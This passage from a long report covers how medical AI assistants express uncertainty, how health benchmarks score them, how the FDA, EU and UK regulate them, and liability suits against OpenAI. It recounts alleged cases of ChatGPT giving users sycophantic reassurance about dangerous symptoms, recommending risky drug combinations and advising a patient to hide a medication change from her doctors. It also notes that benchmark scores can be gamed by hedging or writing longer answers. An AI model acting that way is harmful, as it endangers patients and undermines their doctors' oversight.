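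*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), which examined why physicians disagree when they assess answers to health questions, offers some indirect support for this approach. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when someone could have supplied missing information, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself was ambiguous (odds ratio 1.01). Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so most disagreement had other causes, but an assistant can reduce this kind of uncertainty by asking questions.

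Conditional advice has drawbacks. The user must be able to check the condition, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a long list of conditions could make her trust the answer more without helping her judge it better. One or two conditions that would change what she does are probably enough. Automated scoring can also undervalue such advice, as it did in the replication of the ChatGPT Health test.

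### How laboratories ask for and score uncertainty

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to limit harm from mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). By December 2025, the Model Spec ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. The ranking alone therefore can't determine whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure. They also describe a "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. This implies that a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, a threshold that would be too low for a question about a dangerous drug interaction.

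OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that ChatGPT should explain uncertainty in health answers "without overstating confidence". Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company, partly to identify where answers sound too confident. Their judgements become scoring criteria for later models. The announcement gives no calibration error, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT is right when it sounds sure.

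The company's main public test is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that it developed with 262 physicians. The physicians wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, with points for what a good answer should include and deductions for what it should avoid. One of the test's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that this theme covers whether a model expresses appropriate uncertainty when the clinical situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak.

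*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which describes a method of training on such criteria, gives the example of a user who asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points if it claims the tea works as well as antidepressants. It gains 8 for explaining that the tea is not a sufficient treatment by itself, and 7 for discussing the trials while making clear that the effect is uncertain. On these three criteria, the model scored −10 before the training and 15 after it.

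This improves on accuracy scoring because it penalises overclaiming and rewards appropriate doubt. But it tests whether an answer hedges where physicians think it should, not whether the answer's confidence matches outcomes. A model could earn full marks for writing that a treatment "may help" without anyone checking how often the treatments it describes that way do help.

Average scores can also hide occasional bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. Scores have risen since then.

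OpenAI now also uses a newer version, HealthBench Professional. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports that further training raised the model's score on this version from 0.503 to 0.662, and its score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 0.222 to 0.368. Before that training, most of the points the model lost were for leaving out things the physicians had asked for, not for making statements they had penalised. The easiest way to recover such points may be to write longer answers, which participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted more even when the answers were no more accurate.

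## How regulators treat general-purpose assistants that give medical guidance

OpenAI decides for itself which health tests ChatGPT has to pass, while Natural Cycles had to show the FDA how many of its users became pregnant. The requirements differ mainly because the companies say their products are for different things, even though both products can give a user the same advice.

### The same question to an app and an assistant

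Suppose a woman wants to know whether she can have unprotected sex today. She opens Natural Cycles, which has her waking temperatures for the past month, and sees a green day, meaning the app predicts she isn't fertile. Then she pastes the same temperatures and her period dates into a general-purpose assistant. It replies that her temperature rose four days ago and has stayed up, so she has probably ovulated and today should be safe.

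Both answers are predictions from the same data, and she could act on either of them that evening. The FDA's rule for contraceptive software, 21 CFR 884.5370, describes software that uses personal data to separate fertile from non-fertile days and then makes recommendations about contraception. The assistant has just done this. But the rule applies only to devices, which US law defines by their purpose. The definition, which FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes, covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treatment or prevention, and products intended to affect how the body works. A company that offers its assistant only as a tool for answering questions on any subject can argue that the assistant has no such purpose.

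Natural Cycles therefore needs a clinical study, evidence that users understand the app, and a label that compares it with other contraceptives. The company behind the general-purpose assistant needs none of these, and no device rule requires it to find out how often the assistant's medical answers are wrong.

The FDA could in principle regulate only an assistant's contraceptive advice. When a product has several functions, the agency assesses only those that count as medical devices. This works well if the functions are separate, as with a phone that also runs a glucose app. It is harder to apply to an assistant, because the same model can suggest a recipe in one reply and give contraceptive advice in the next.

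### An exemption for doctors' software

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
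- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

Consumer assistants fail the third criterion because they make recommendations to patients or caregivers. The FDA writes that such functions "meet the definition of a device". One of its examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, glucose and planned activity. Software that analyses continuous glucose readings fails the first criterion even if a doctor uses it, because repeated readings, unlike a single laboratory glucose result, form a pattern.

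The FDA does not review every health tool for consumers, and it has said that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for some low-risk software. Its policy on mobile medical apps gives the example of software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A company could argue that this policy covers an assistant that answers a question about a pain in the side, but the argument would be much weaker for an assistant that calculates insulin doses.

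The January 2026 revision of the decision-support guidance mainly helped companies that make software for doctors. The FDA had previously expected exempt software to offer several options. It now tolerates a single recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic for the doctor to consider, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can qualify for this leniency, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, a law firm's summary, calls the leniency towards single recommendations the most notable change and notes that the policies on software for patients still apply. Another firm's analysis, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concludes that the revision was not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

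The guidance also has useful advice on communicating uncertainty, but it is about communicating with professionals. The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, a company describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software. The description should include the study results and any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. The FDA warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and expects it to be worse when a decision is urgent.

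The woman with the temperature chart could use the same information. The assistant could tell her that three temperatures are missing and that nobody has tested it as a contraceptive. She needs this more than a doctor would because she is less able to spot a mistake. FDA review might make up for her lack of expertise, but if the company can keep its assistant outside the definition of a regulated device, she gets neither the review nor the explanation.

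### The wellness policy

The FDA also leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone. These are meant for purposes such as fitness, sleep or weight management, or for healthy habits that may help people live with a chronic disease. The agency doesn't check whether such products are devices, and it cautions that the policy is not evidence that they work.

The list doesn't include contraception, and the FDA also tells companies to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, which it does for contraceptive software. So neither this policy nor the decision-support exemption would protect an assistant that a company promoted for avoiding pregnancy. The FDA doesn't review ordinary assistants because their companies don't promote them for that use.

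The January 2026 revision of the wellness policy matters more to consumers than the decision-support one. It allows some wearables that don't pierce the skin to estimate blood pressure or glucose if the company has validated the values and doesn't offer them for medical decisions. The policy excludes products meant for dosing, but a person with diabetes could still dose from a watch's reading, the danger that led the FDA to warn about such watches in 2024.

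Sensors that pierce the skin remain outside the policy, even if a company sells them only to people without diabetes. Software that comments on their readings may not need FDA review. In 2024, for example, Dexcom gave users of its non-prescription sensors a generative AI tool that turns their data into personal wellness advice. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom said it did not need to submit the tool to the FDA first. Users can therefore get advice about an FDA-reviewed sensor's readings from software the FDA has not reviewed.

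The policy also gives companies a reason to keep their warnings vague. A wellness product may tell a user that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. The FDA has good reason for this, because a company should have evidence for a more specific claim. But a product would lose its wellness status by telling users that, for example, 10 in 100 people with such readings have a certain condition, even if the company had good evidence for that figure. The British guidance on symptom checkers has a similar effect.

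### Disclaimers and marketing

OpenAI said ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but in the same announcement it invited users to connect their medical records and promoted physicians' work on the product's advice about how urgently to seek care. Symptom checkers give the same kind of advice, which is hard to give without some view of what might be wrong.

A disclaimer supports a company's claim that its assistant is not a medical device, but doesn't settle the question. Under 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the company's "objective intent", which the FDA can infer from advertising, the product's design and uses the company knows about. OpenAI knows about the medical use, since it publishes how many people ask ChatGPT health questions. But many of those questions need only general information, such as what a cholesterol test measures, and a medical encyclopedia that gives the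 same information is not a device. The case for regulation is strongest when a company invites people to upload their own data and the assistant tells them what to do that day.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is the agency's most detailed discussion so far of how it might regulate these devices. It is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, not draft or final guidance. It does not change policy or address whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need.

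The FDA's discussion paper also leaves open which functions are medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this gap critically important for many developers. Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

Under the paper's approach, risk would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first factor ranges from giving information, to directing the user to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision or fully on its own. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison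 ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to change an insulin dose ranks high.

The boundary between informing and directing is gradual, and a conversation can cross it without the user noticing. These invented replies to the woman's question show how:

| Reply | What the assistant is doing |
|---|---|
| "Body temperature usually rises after ovulation." | Giving general information |
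| "Your temperatures suggest that you ovulated about four days ago." | Interpreting her data |
| "Yes, today is safe." | Directing a decision |
| "Yes, today is safe, but talk to your doctor if you have concerns." | Still directing a decision |

The last row reflects the FDA's view, as Innolitics reports it, that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. If this became policy, companies could no longer use a standard disclaimer to lower the risk rating of a specific instruction.

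The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk because patients are less able to judge an output's reliability, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency would treat both missed emergencies and needless referrals as safety problems, so an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would do badly.

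### Testing an assistant like a doctor

The FDA says the proposed "competency-based" testing was inspired by how physicians train and qualify. A company would first run its finished product through benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Testing the underlying language model alone would not be enough, which makes sense because the replication of the ChatGPT Health study found that instructions added to a model can greatly change its triage.

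The paper lists ten areas for benchmarks, and several of them concern problems that researchers have found in assistants:

| Area | What the FDA wants tests to examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Too much reassurance, and referrals that are too urgent or not urgent enough |
| Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too soon |
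| Communication | Health literacy, coercive language and automation bias |
| Robustness | Whether advice changes when someone rewords the question |

The entry on calibration improves on the special controls for contraceptive apps, which don't require companies to check or display probabilities. But avoiding false confidence is a looser requirement than calibration. An assistant could hedge wherever it should and still be wrong on half the answers it gives with 80% stated confidence. A company would have to compare stated confidence with outcomes to detect this.

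Benchmarks also can't measure how a worried person will understand an answer. To address this, the paper suggests five kinds of confirmation: tests on real patients' past data, running the product in a clinic without showing anyone its output, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies of patients. Conversations with trained actors would be a better test than a written exam, but the actors know which symptoms belong to the case, whereas many participants in the Oxford trial left important ones out. A prospective study could measure whether users understood the advice and acted on it. The FDA suggests that not every product would need one. That is reasonable for low-risk advice, but it would leave a serious gap in the evidence for an assistant that tells people whether to go to hospital.

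In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under clinicians' supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversation on the outside with a fixed protocol inside. A product with such a narrow task is much easier to test than a general-purpose assistant, which has no fixed protocol to check.

### Monitoring after sale

An assistant can receive endless variations of a question, and its company can change the model at any time. The FDA therefore asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. To monitor an assistant, companies could repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. A pilot programme called TEMPO already takes a similar approach. It lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation, and one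 participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reports.

Reviewing random conversations would be a weak check on how an assistant handles rare emergencies. Suppose clinicians read 2,000 health conversations a month, and 0.5% involve something life-threatening, the share that Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assumed for episodes of symptoms. The sample would contain about ten emergencies. If the assistant mishandled one emergency in ten, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it handled all ten well. The company could strengthen the check by selecting more conversations about symptoms such as chest pain.

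Even then, the reviewers would see only the conversation. They would not learn whether the man with chest pain went to hospital or the woman became pregnant, so they could judge whether the advice was reasonable but not whether the predictions were calibrated.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), an article on a law firm's blog, notes that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Lenz writes that FDA guidance on other devices allows for a similar trade, with less evidence required before sale in return for more monitoring afterward, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice. Innolitics strongly favours the trade, partly because studies before sale can bankrupt a small company. That concern is fair but applies much less to the companies behind the most popular assistants.

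The FDA also suggests voluntary, confidential files on foundation models, the general models on which other companies build medical products. A file could describe a model's training data, its known failures in healthcare and how its developer will announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its application, with the developer's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that this would involve model developers without making them responsible for a specific device. The files would help the FDA review a symptom checker built on another company's model, but they would do little for people who ask a general-purpose assistant directly, since the files are confidential and no one has to apply for clearance for such an assistant.

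### Responses from industry, doctors and patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. One of the most detailed was *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, submitted on the deadline of 19 October. The Chamber supports judging risk by both action and consequence, but it wants the FDA to settle whether a function is a device before applying the framework, and to publish clear criteria with worked examples. It accepts that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive.

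The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that risk depends on how urgent the decision is and whether someone qualified checks the output before it affects care. A tool that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment is safer than one that changes a dose. But by the same reasoning, an assistant that advises someone at home at night belongs near the top of the risk scale, because nobody qualified checks its answer.

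The Chamber would also replace tests of general "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, so that people do not assume an assistant that passes is as capable as a doctor. However, someone would still have to decide which tasks to test for a product that has no defined list of them.

Doctors' groups focused more on responsibility. They want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA, the largest association of American physicians, called for risk-based oversight.

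*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also commented. Their priorities are clearer from their responses to an earlier FDA request for views on monitoring AI devices, where they asked for stronger reporting of problems after sale. According to Healthcare Dive, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, while device companies opposed new universal requirements. If companies keep opposing such requirements while asking for lighter review before sale, the FDA would gain little from the trade it is considering.

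*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that groups were already divided in January 2025. The device lobby group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. In early November 2026, the FDA was still planning to develop a policy, according to Reuter.

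### State laws on medical titles

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job. States license doctors and nurses, and several have passed laws to stop software from posing as either.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from implying, in advertising or in their replies, that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Oregon bars software from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and Illinois bans AI from providing therapy.

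These laws remove one false reason to trust an answer, but most don't address the answer's accuracy or how sure the assistant should sound. An assistant could say "I'm not a doctor, but today is definitely safe" and still comply with a law on medical titles. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted confident wording even though they knew a language model had written it.

### The European Union and Britain

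The woman would encounter much the same gap in Europe. The EU's device regulation explicitly covers products for controlling conception, so a contraceptive app counts as a device even though pregnancy is not a disease. But the regulation, too, defines a product's purpose by what its maker states in the labelling, instructions and promotional material. Its recitals add that general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in healthcare. If a company gives its assistant a medical purpose, Rule 11 would usually put it in Class IIa or higher, which requires an outside review.

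The EU's AI Act also applies to assistants that are not medical devices. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. None of these rules requires a company to measure how often its assistant's medical advice is wrong.

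The EU AI Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" AI include stating a system's accuracy in its instructions. They cover AI in medical devices that need an outside review. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2027 for such devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. A contraceptive app that uses AI would have to comply, but a general-purpose assistant that answered the same question would not, unless its company had given it a medical purpose.

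Britain also relies on intended purpose. In 2023 the MHRA wrote that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted for or directed at medical use probably is one. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

Advertising rules apply whether or not a product is a device, so the ASA could object to an exaggerated claim about an assistant, as it did with Natural Cycles. But it could not act on a wrong answer in a private conversation, because that answer is not an advertisement.

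## Who is liable when a person acts on a wrong prediction

No device rule required OpenAI to measure how often ChatGPT's medical advice was wrong, so people who say the advice harmed them have sued. Courts must apply law developed for drugs and machinery to predictions that will sometimes be wrong even if the software has no defect.

### Winters v. OpenAI

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in San Francisco. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which presents his side. No court has decided whether it is true.

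Winters began using GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in June 2024. He asked it more and more about his health and uploaded test results. In October 2024, its answer about a numb thigh still included advice on when to see a doctor. By March 2025, its answers recommended doses of supplements and rarely included reminders to consult a professional.

In June 2025 he had several dizzy spells, one of them while preaching. ChatGPT attributed them to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. Its replies endorsed his resting in a recliner and described him as already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". They suggested that his condition would become serious only after another 8 to 10 episodes. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT's reply described his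 choice as "incredibly brave". In July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT described as "very likely another minor piece of the long story" and "not something dangerous".

On 13 July he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. Doctors found large clots in both lungs and attributed them to his lack of movement. One doctor rejected the diagnosis of dysautonomia.

These alleged replies include two numbers and a "very likely", but the complaint gives no indication that anyone had checked such statements against patients' outcomes.

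Winters makes eight claims, most of them for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. He wants damages and an order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help and to refuse requests for diagnosis or treatment. He also wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI began offering it to all American adults the day after he sued.

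OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February.

### Other suits over health advice

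Three other suits concern drugs or physical harm, and all their claims are still allegations. In May 2026, the parents of Samuel Nelson, a student who had died of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI. They say ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

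David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, says he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he claims it helped him choose drugs, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor.

Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). She cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Her parents also say that ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By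 Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*).

The first rulings may come from twelve older suits that raise some of the same questions, including whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026, a San Francisco court began coordinating these suits, which mostly concern delusions and suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

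### Product, service or speech

Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The rule covers products, and American courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software might also count as a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

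A fertility app that uses temperatures to mark a day green looks more like a chart than a book. An assistant is harder to classify because it can write an essay about ovulation and also tell a woman that today is safe. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, proceed if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Winters' lawyers take the same approach, targeting features such as ChatGPT's memory, flattery and human-like tone. But his injury also depends on what the answers said, so OpenAI can argue that he is suing over speech.

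### Defective design

California has two tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must justify the design.

Stated uncertainty matters most under the first test. A woman who has read that 7 in 100 users become pregnant in a year can't reasonably expect the app never to fail. OpenAI gave Winters no comparable figure, so a jury would have to decide how reliable an ordinary person would expect ChatGPT to be. The complaint's language on this point, "delusional and conspiratorial convictions during a mental health crisis", has little to do with a blood clot.

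Under the second test, plaintiffs usually propose a safer design. Winters argues that ChatGPT could have ended the conversation, as it already did with some requests for copyrighted material. Ending the conversation might have made him less dependent on ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still would not have told him to go to hospital. An assistant that asked about warning signs and then sent him to hospital would be a more convincing alternative.

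### Failure to warn and negligence

For a strict-liability warning claim, Winters must show that OpenAI knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users would not recognise, that its warning was inadequate, and that a better warning would probably have prevented the harm. According to the complaint, the product's only label was "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." The label discloses that errors happen, but not how often they happen or that they might include reassurance about a dangerous symptom.

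A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct, so the plaintiff must show that the company owed users reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the injury. Winters alleges that Altman cut safety testing from months to days to launch before a competitor. Evidence about calibration could help either side. The company could show that it took care if it had measured its errors and corrected the worst ones. It would have trouble defending itself if it had found a high error rate and kept quiet.

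Liability could discourage companies from measuring errors, since internal tests can become evidence against them. The "could have known" standard reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because a company can't always escape liability by skipping a test that any careful competitor would run.

### Misrepresentation

A claim for negligent misrepresentation generally requires a false statement of fact, made without reasonable grounds, on which the plaintiff reasonably relied. This test is hard to apply to predictions. If a company tells users they have a 3% risk and its predictions are calibrated, the statement was true even for the three in 100 who were harmed. But a company that makes up the 3% has misrepresented its evidence to all of those users, including the ones who come to no harm.

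Winters argues that OpenAI's practices violated California's unfair competition law because they were likely to deceive consumers. Under that law, courts can order refunds and changes in business practices, but not compensation for an injury. Winters does not bring a separate misrepresentation claim.

### Practising medicine without a licence

California lets only licensed people practise medicine. If a company breaks such a licensing law, a court can presume that it was negligent, provided the violation caused the harm, the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the plaintiff belongs to the group the law protects. The company must then show that it took reasonable care.

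Winters relies on the licensing law and on AB 489, California's law against AI posing as a licensed professional. AB 489 is a weak basis for his claim because it took effect in January 2026, nearly six months after his embolism. The licensing law was in force then, but a court would still have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question.

Licensing rules restrict who can give medical advice, however good the advice is. An unlicensed company could therefore break the law by giving a perfectly calibrated diagnosis. Stating uncertainty would help only if it made the answer less like a diagnosis and more like general information. Telling someone "you have an 80% chance of dysautonomia" is still close to a diagnosis.

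### What one pregnancy can prove

In *Richardson v LRC Products* (2000), an English court rejected a claim by a woman who became pregnant after a condom broke. The judge found no proof of a defect and noted that nobody supposes any contraceptive to be 100% effective.

The same reasoning applies to an app with a published rate of 6.5 pregnancies per 100 women in a year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a faulty update has doubled the rate to 13. If one woman becomes pregnant, the chance of a fault rises only to

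(0.10 × 0.13) / (0.10 × 0.13 + 0.90 × 0.065) ≈ 18%

Among 10,000 users, a fault would mean about 1,300 pregnancies in a year instead of 650, which would be clear evidence. But only the company has those numbers, so a plaintiff may need a court order to get them.

She would also have to link the pregnancy to a wrong prediction. In the FDA's 2018 figures for Natural Cycles, about one in eleven pregnancies were method failures. If she had unprotected sex only on green days, her case on this point would be much stronger. The company could still reply that it had disclosed a small rate of method failure.

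### An undisclosed rate for her group

A failure-to-warn claim can succeed even if the app works as designed. Suppose a company publishes an average rate of 6.5 pregnancies per 100 women per year but hides a rate of 8.6 among women who recently stopped hormonal contraception. A woman in that group who becomes pregnant could sue over the missing warning. Natural Cycles does warn this group of a higher risk.

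The excess risk alone doesn't help her much. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so some American courts look for at least a doubling of risk when the evidence is statistical. In her group, only (8.6 − 6.5)/8.6, or 24%, of the pregnancies are in excess of the number the published rate would predict.

But the warning claim depends on what she would have done if she had known the higher rate:

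| Her choice if she had known | Pregnancies per 100 women a year | Chance of avoiding this pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| The same app | 8.6 | 0% |
| The pill | 7 | 19% |
| A copper intrauterine device | 0.8 | 91% |

The last column assumes that the women who would become pregnant with the safer method would also become pregnant with the app. If so, a woman who sues can show probable causation if the jury believes she would have chosen the device, but not if it believes she would have chosen the pill. A woman who had asked her doctor about a device before choosing the app would be more convincing than one who first thought of it after becoming pregnant.

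### What caused Winters' embolism

Winters could argue that resting in the recliner, as advised, caused his clots, or that the reassurance delayed a diagnosis. According to the complaint, his doctors thought smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms. If so, he may already have had clots before he followed the advice to rest. That would weaken the first argument but strengthen the second, because a hospital might have found the clots in June.

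OpenAI can point to other influences on the plaintiff. An emergency crew that examined him after he fell ill in church thought he was stable. His wife is a nurse, and people around him urged him to see a doctor. California reduces damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, so ignoring their advice could reduce any award. But the chat logs are unusually good evidence that he relied on ChatGPT, because they record his doubts and its replies to them.

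The study of ChatGPT Health that his lawyers cite adds little evidence of causation, because it tested a different product six months after he fell ill.

Suppose 100 people delay care because an AI wrongly advised them to stay home, and prompt treatment would have saved 40 of them from serious injury. Each had a 40% chance of benefiting from treatment, so under California's usual rule all 100 would lose their lawsuits. If treatment would have saved 60, all 100 could win, including the 40 it would not have helped. Some states avoid this result in malpractice cases by compensating patients for the lost chance.

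### Warnings without a doctor

Under the learned-intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then advises the patient. The rule doesn't fit a product that people download themselves, so the company has to warn users directly in terms they can understand.

Courts have already tested the limits of this rule with contraceptives. In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), a woman had a stroke after taking the pill. Massachusetts' highest court held that the maker had to warn users directly, partly because women chose the pill themselves and saw their doctors about it only occasionally. The warning mentioned dangerous blood clots but not the word "stroke", and the court held that a jury could find it inadequate. By the same reasoning, a jury could find that "use protection" is too vague if many users take it to include withdrawal.

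Since 2025, the FDA has allowed doctors to prescribe Natural Cycles. When a doctor prescribes the app, the company could argue that it only had to warn the doctor. That would be a poor result for a patient who uses the app every morning but sees the doctor only once.

### Disclaimers and terms of use

A disclaimer can serve as a warning and can make relying on the product seem less reasonable. Terms of use can limit where and how a user may sue. But American courts generally don't let companies use either to avoid strict liability for injuries from defective products. Terms also may not bind someone who never agreed to them, such as a parent suing over a child's death.

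A disclaimer also carries less weight if the product contradicts it. According to the complaint, OpenAI revised its policies in October 2025 to prohibit users from getting personalised medical advice without involving a licensed professional. Less than three months later, it invited them to connect their medical records. A jury might reasonably doubt that the company expected users to follow the policy.

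### How FDA review affects lawsuits

Federal law stops states from imposing requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to federal ones. This rule, called pre-emption, can block private lawsuits because a verdict against a company also imposes a requirement on it.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks most state-law claims about a device's design and labelling. A plaintiff can still sue if the company broke the federal requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

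510(k) clearance gives companies much less protection from lawsuits. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to older ones. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed, largely because the FDA had compared the pacemaker with existing devices and had not set requirements for its particular design.

It is disputed whether De Novo authorization protects a company from lawsuits. A company can argue that the FDA examined the device's safety and effectiveness and wrote specific requirements for it. Plaintiffs can reply that De Novo review is less demanding than premarket approval and sets controls for a type of device, not a fixed design. Special controls may still block particular claims. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a warning claim over toxic shock syndrome because the FDA had already specified what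 tampon makers must tell users about it.

Natural Cycles, which entered the market by the De Novo route and has since changed its algorithm through a 510(k), could make a similar argument about its required warnings. But the controls that require them don't specify what the company must say about each group's pregnancy rate, so a claim that it failed to disclose a subgroup's rate has a better chance than a claim that the four warnings should have been worded differently.

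Special controls can also help plaintiffs. The FDA's rule for glucose sensors limits how often readings may be wrong, so data showing that a batch was far outside those limits would be good evidence of a defect.

A general-purpose assistant that never went through FDA device review gets none of this protection. Its company avoids the cost of review but can't tell a court that the FDA accepted the assistant's error rate.

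### The EU's new liability directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and services people use online, except free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

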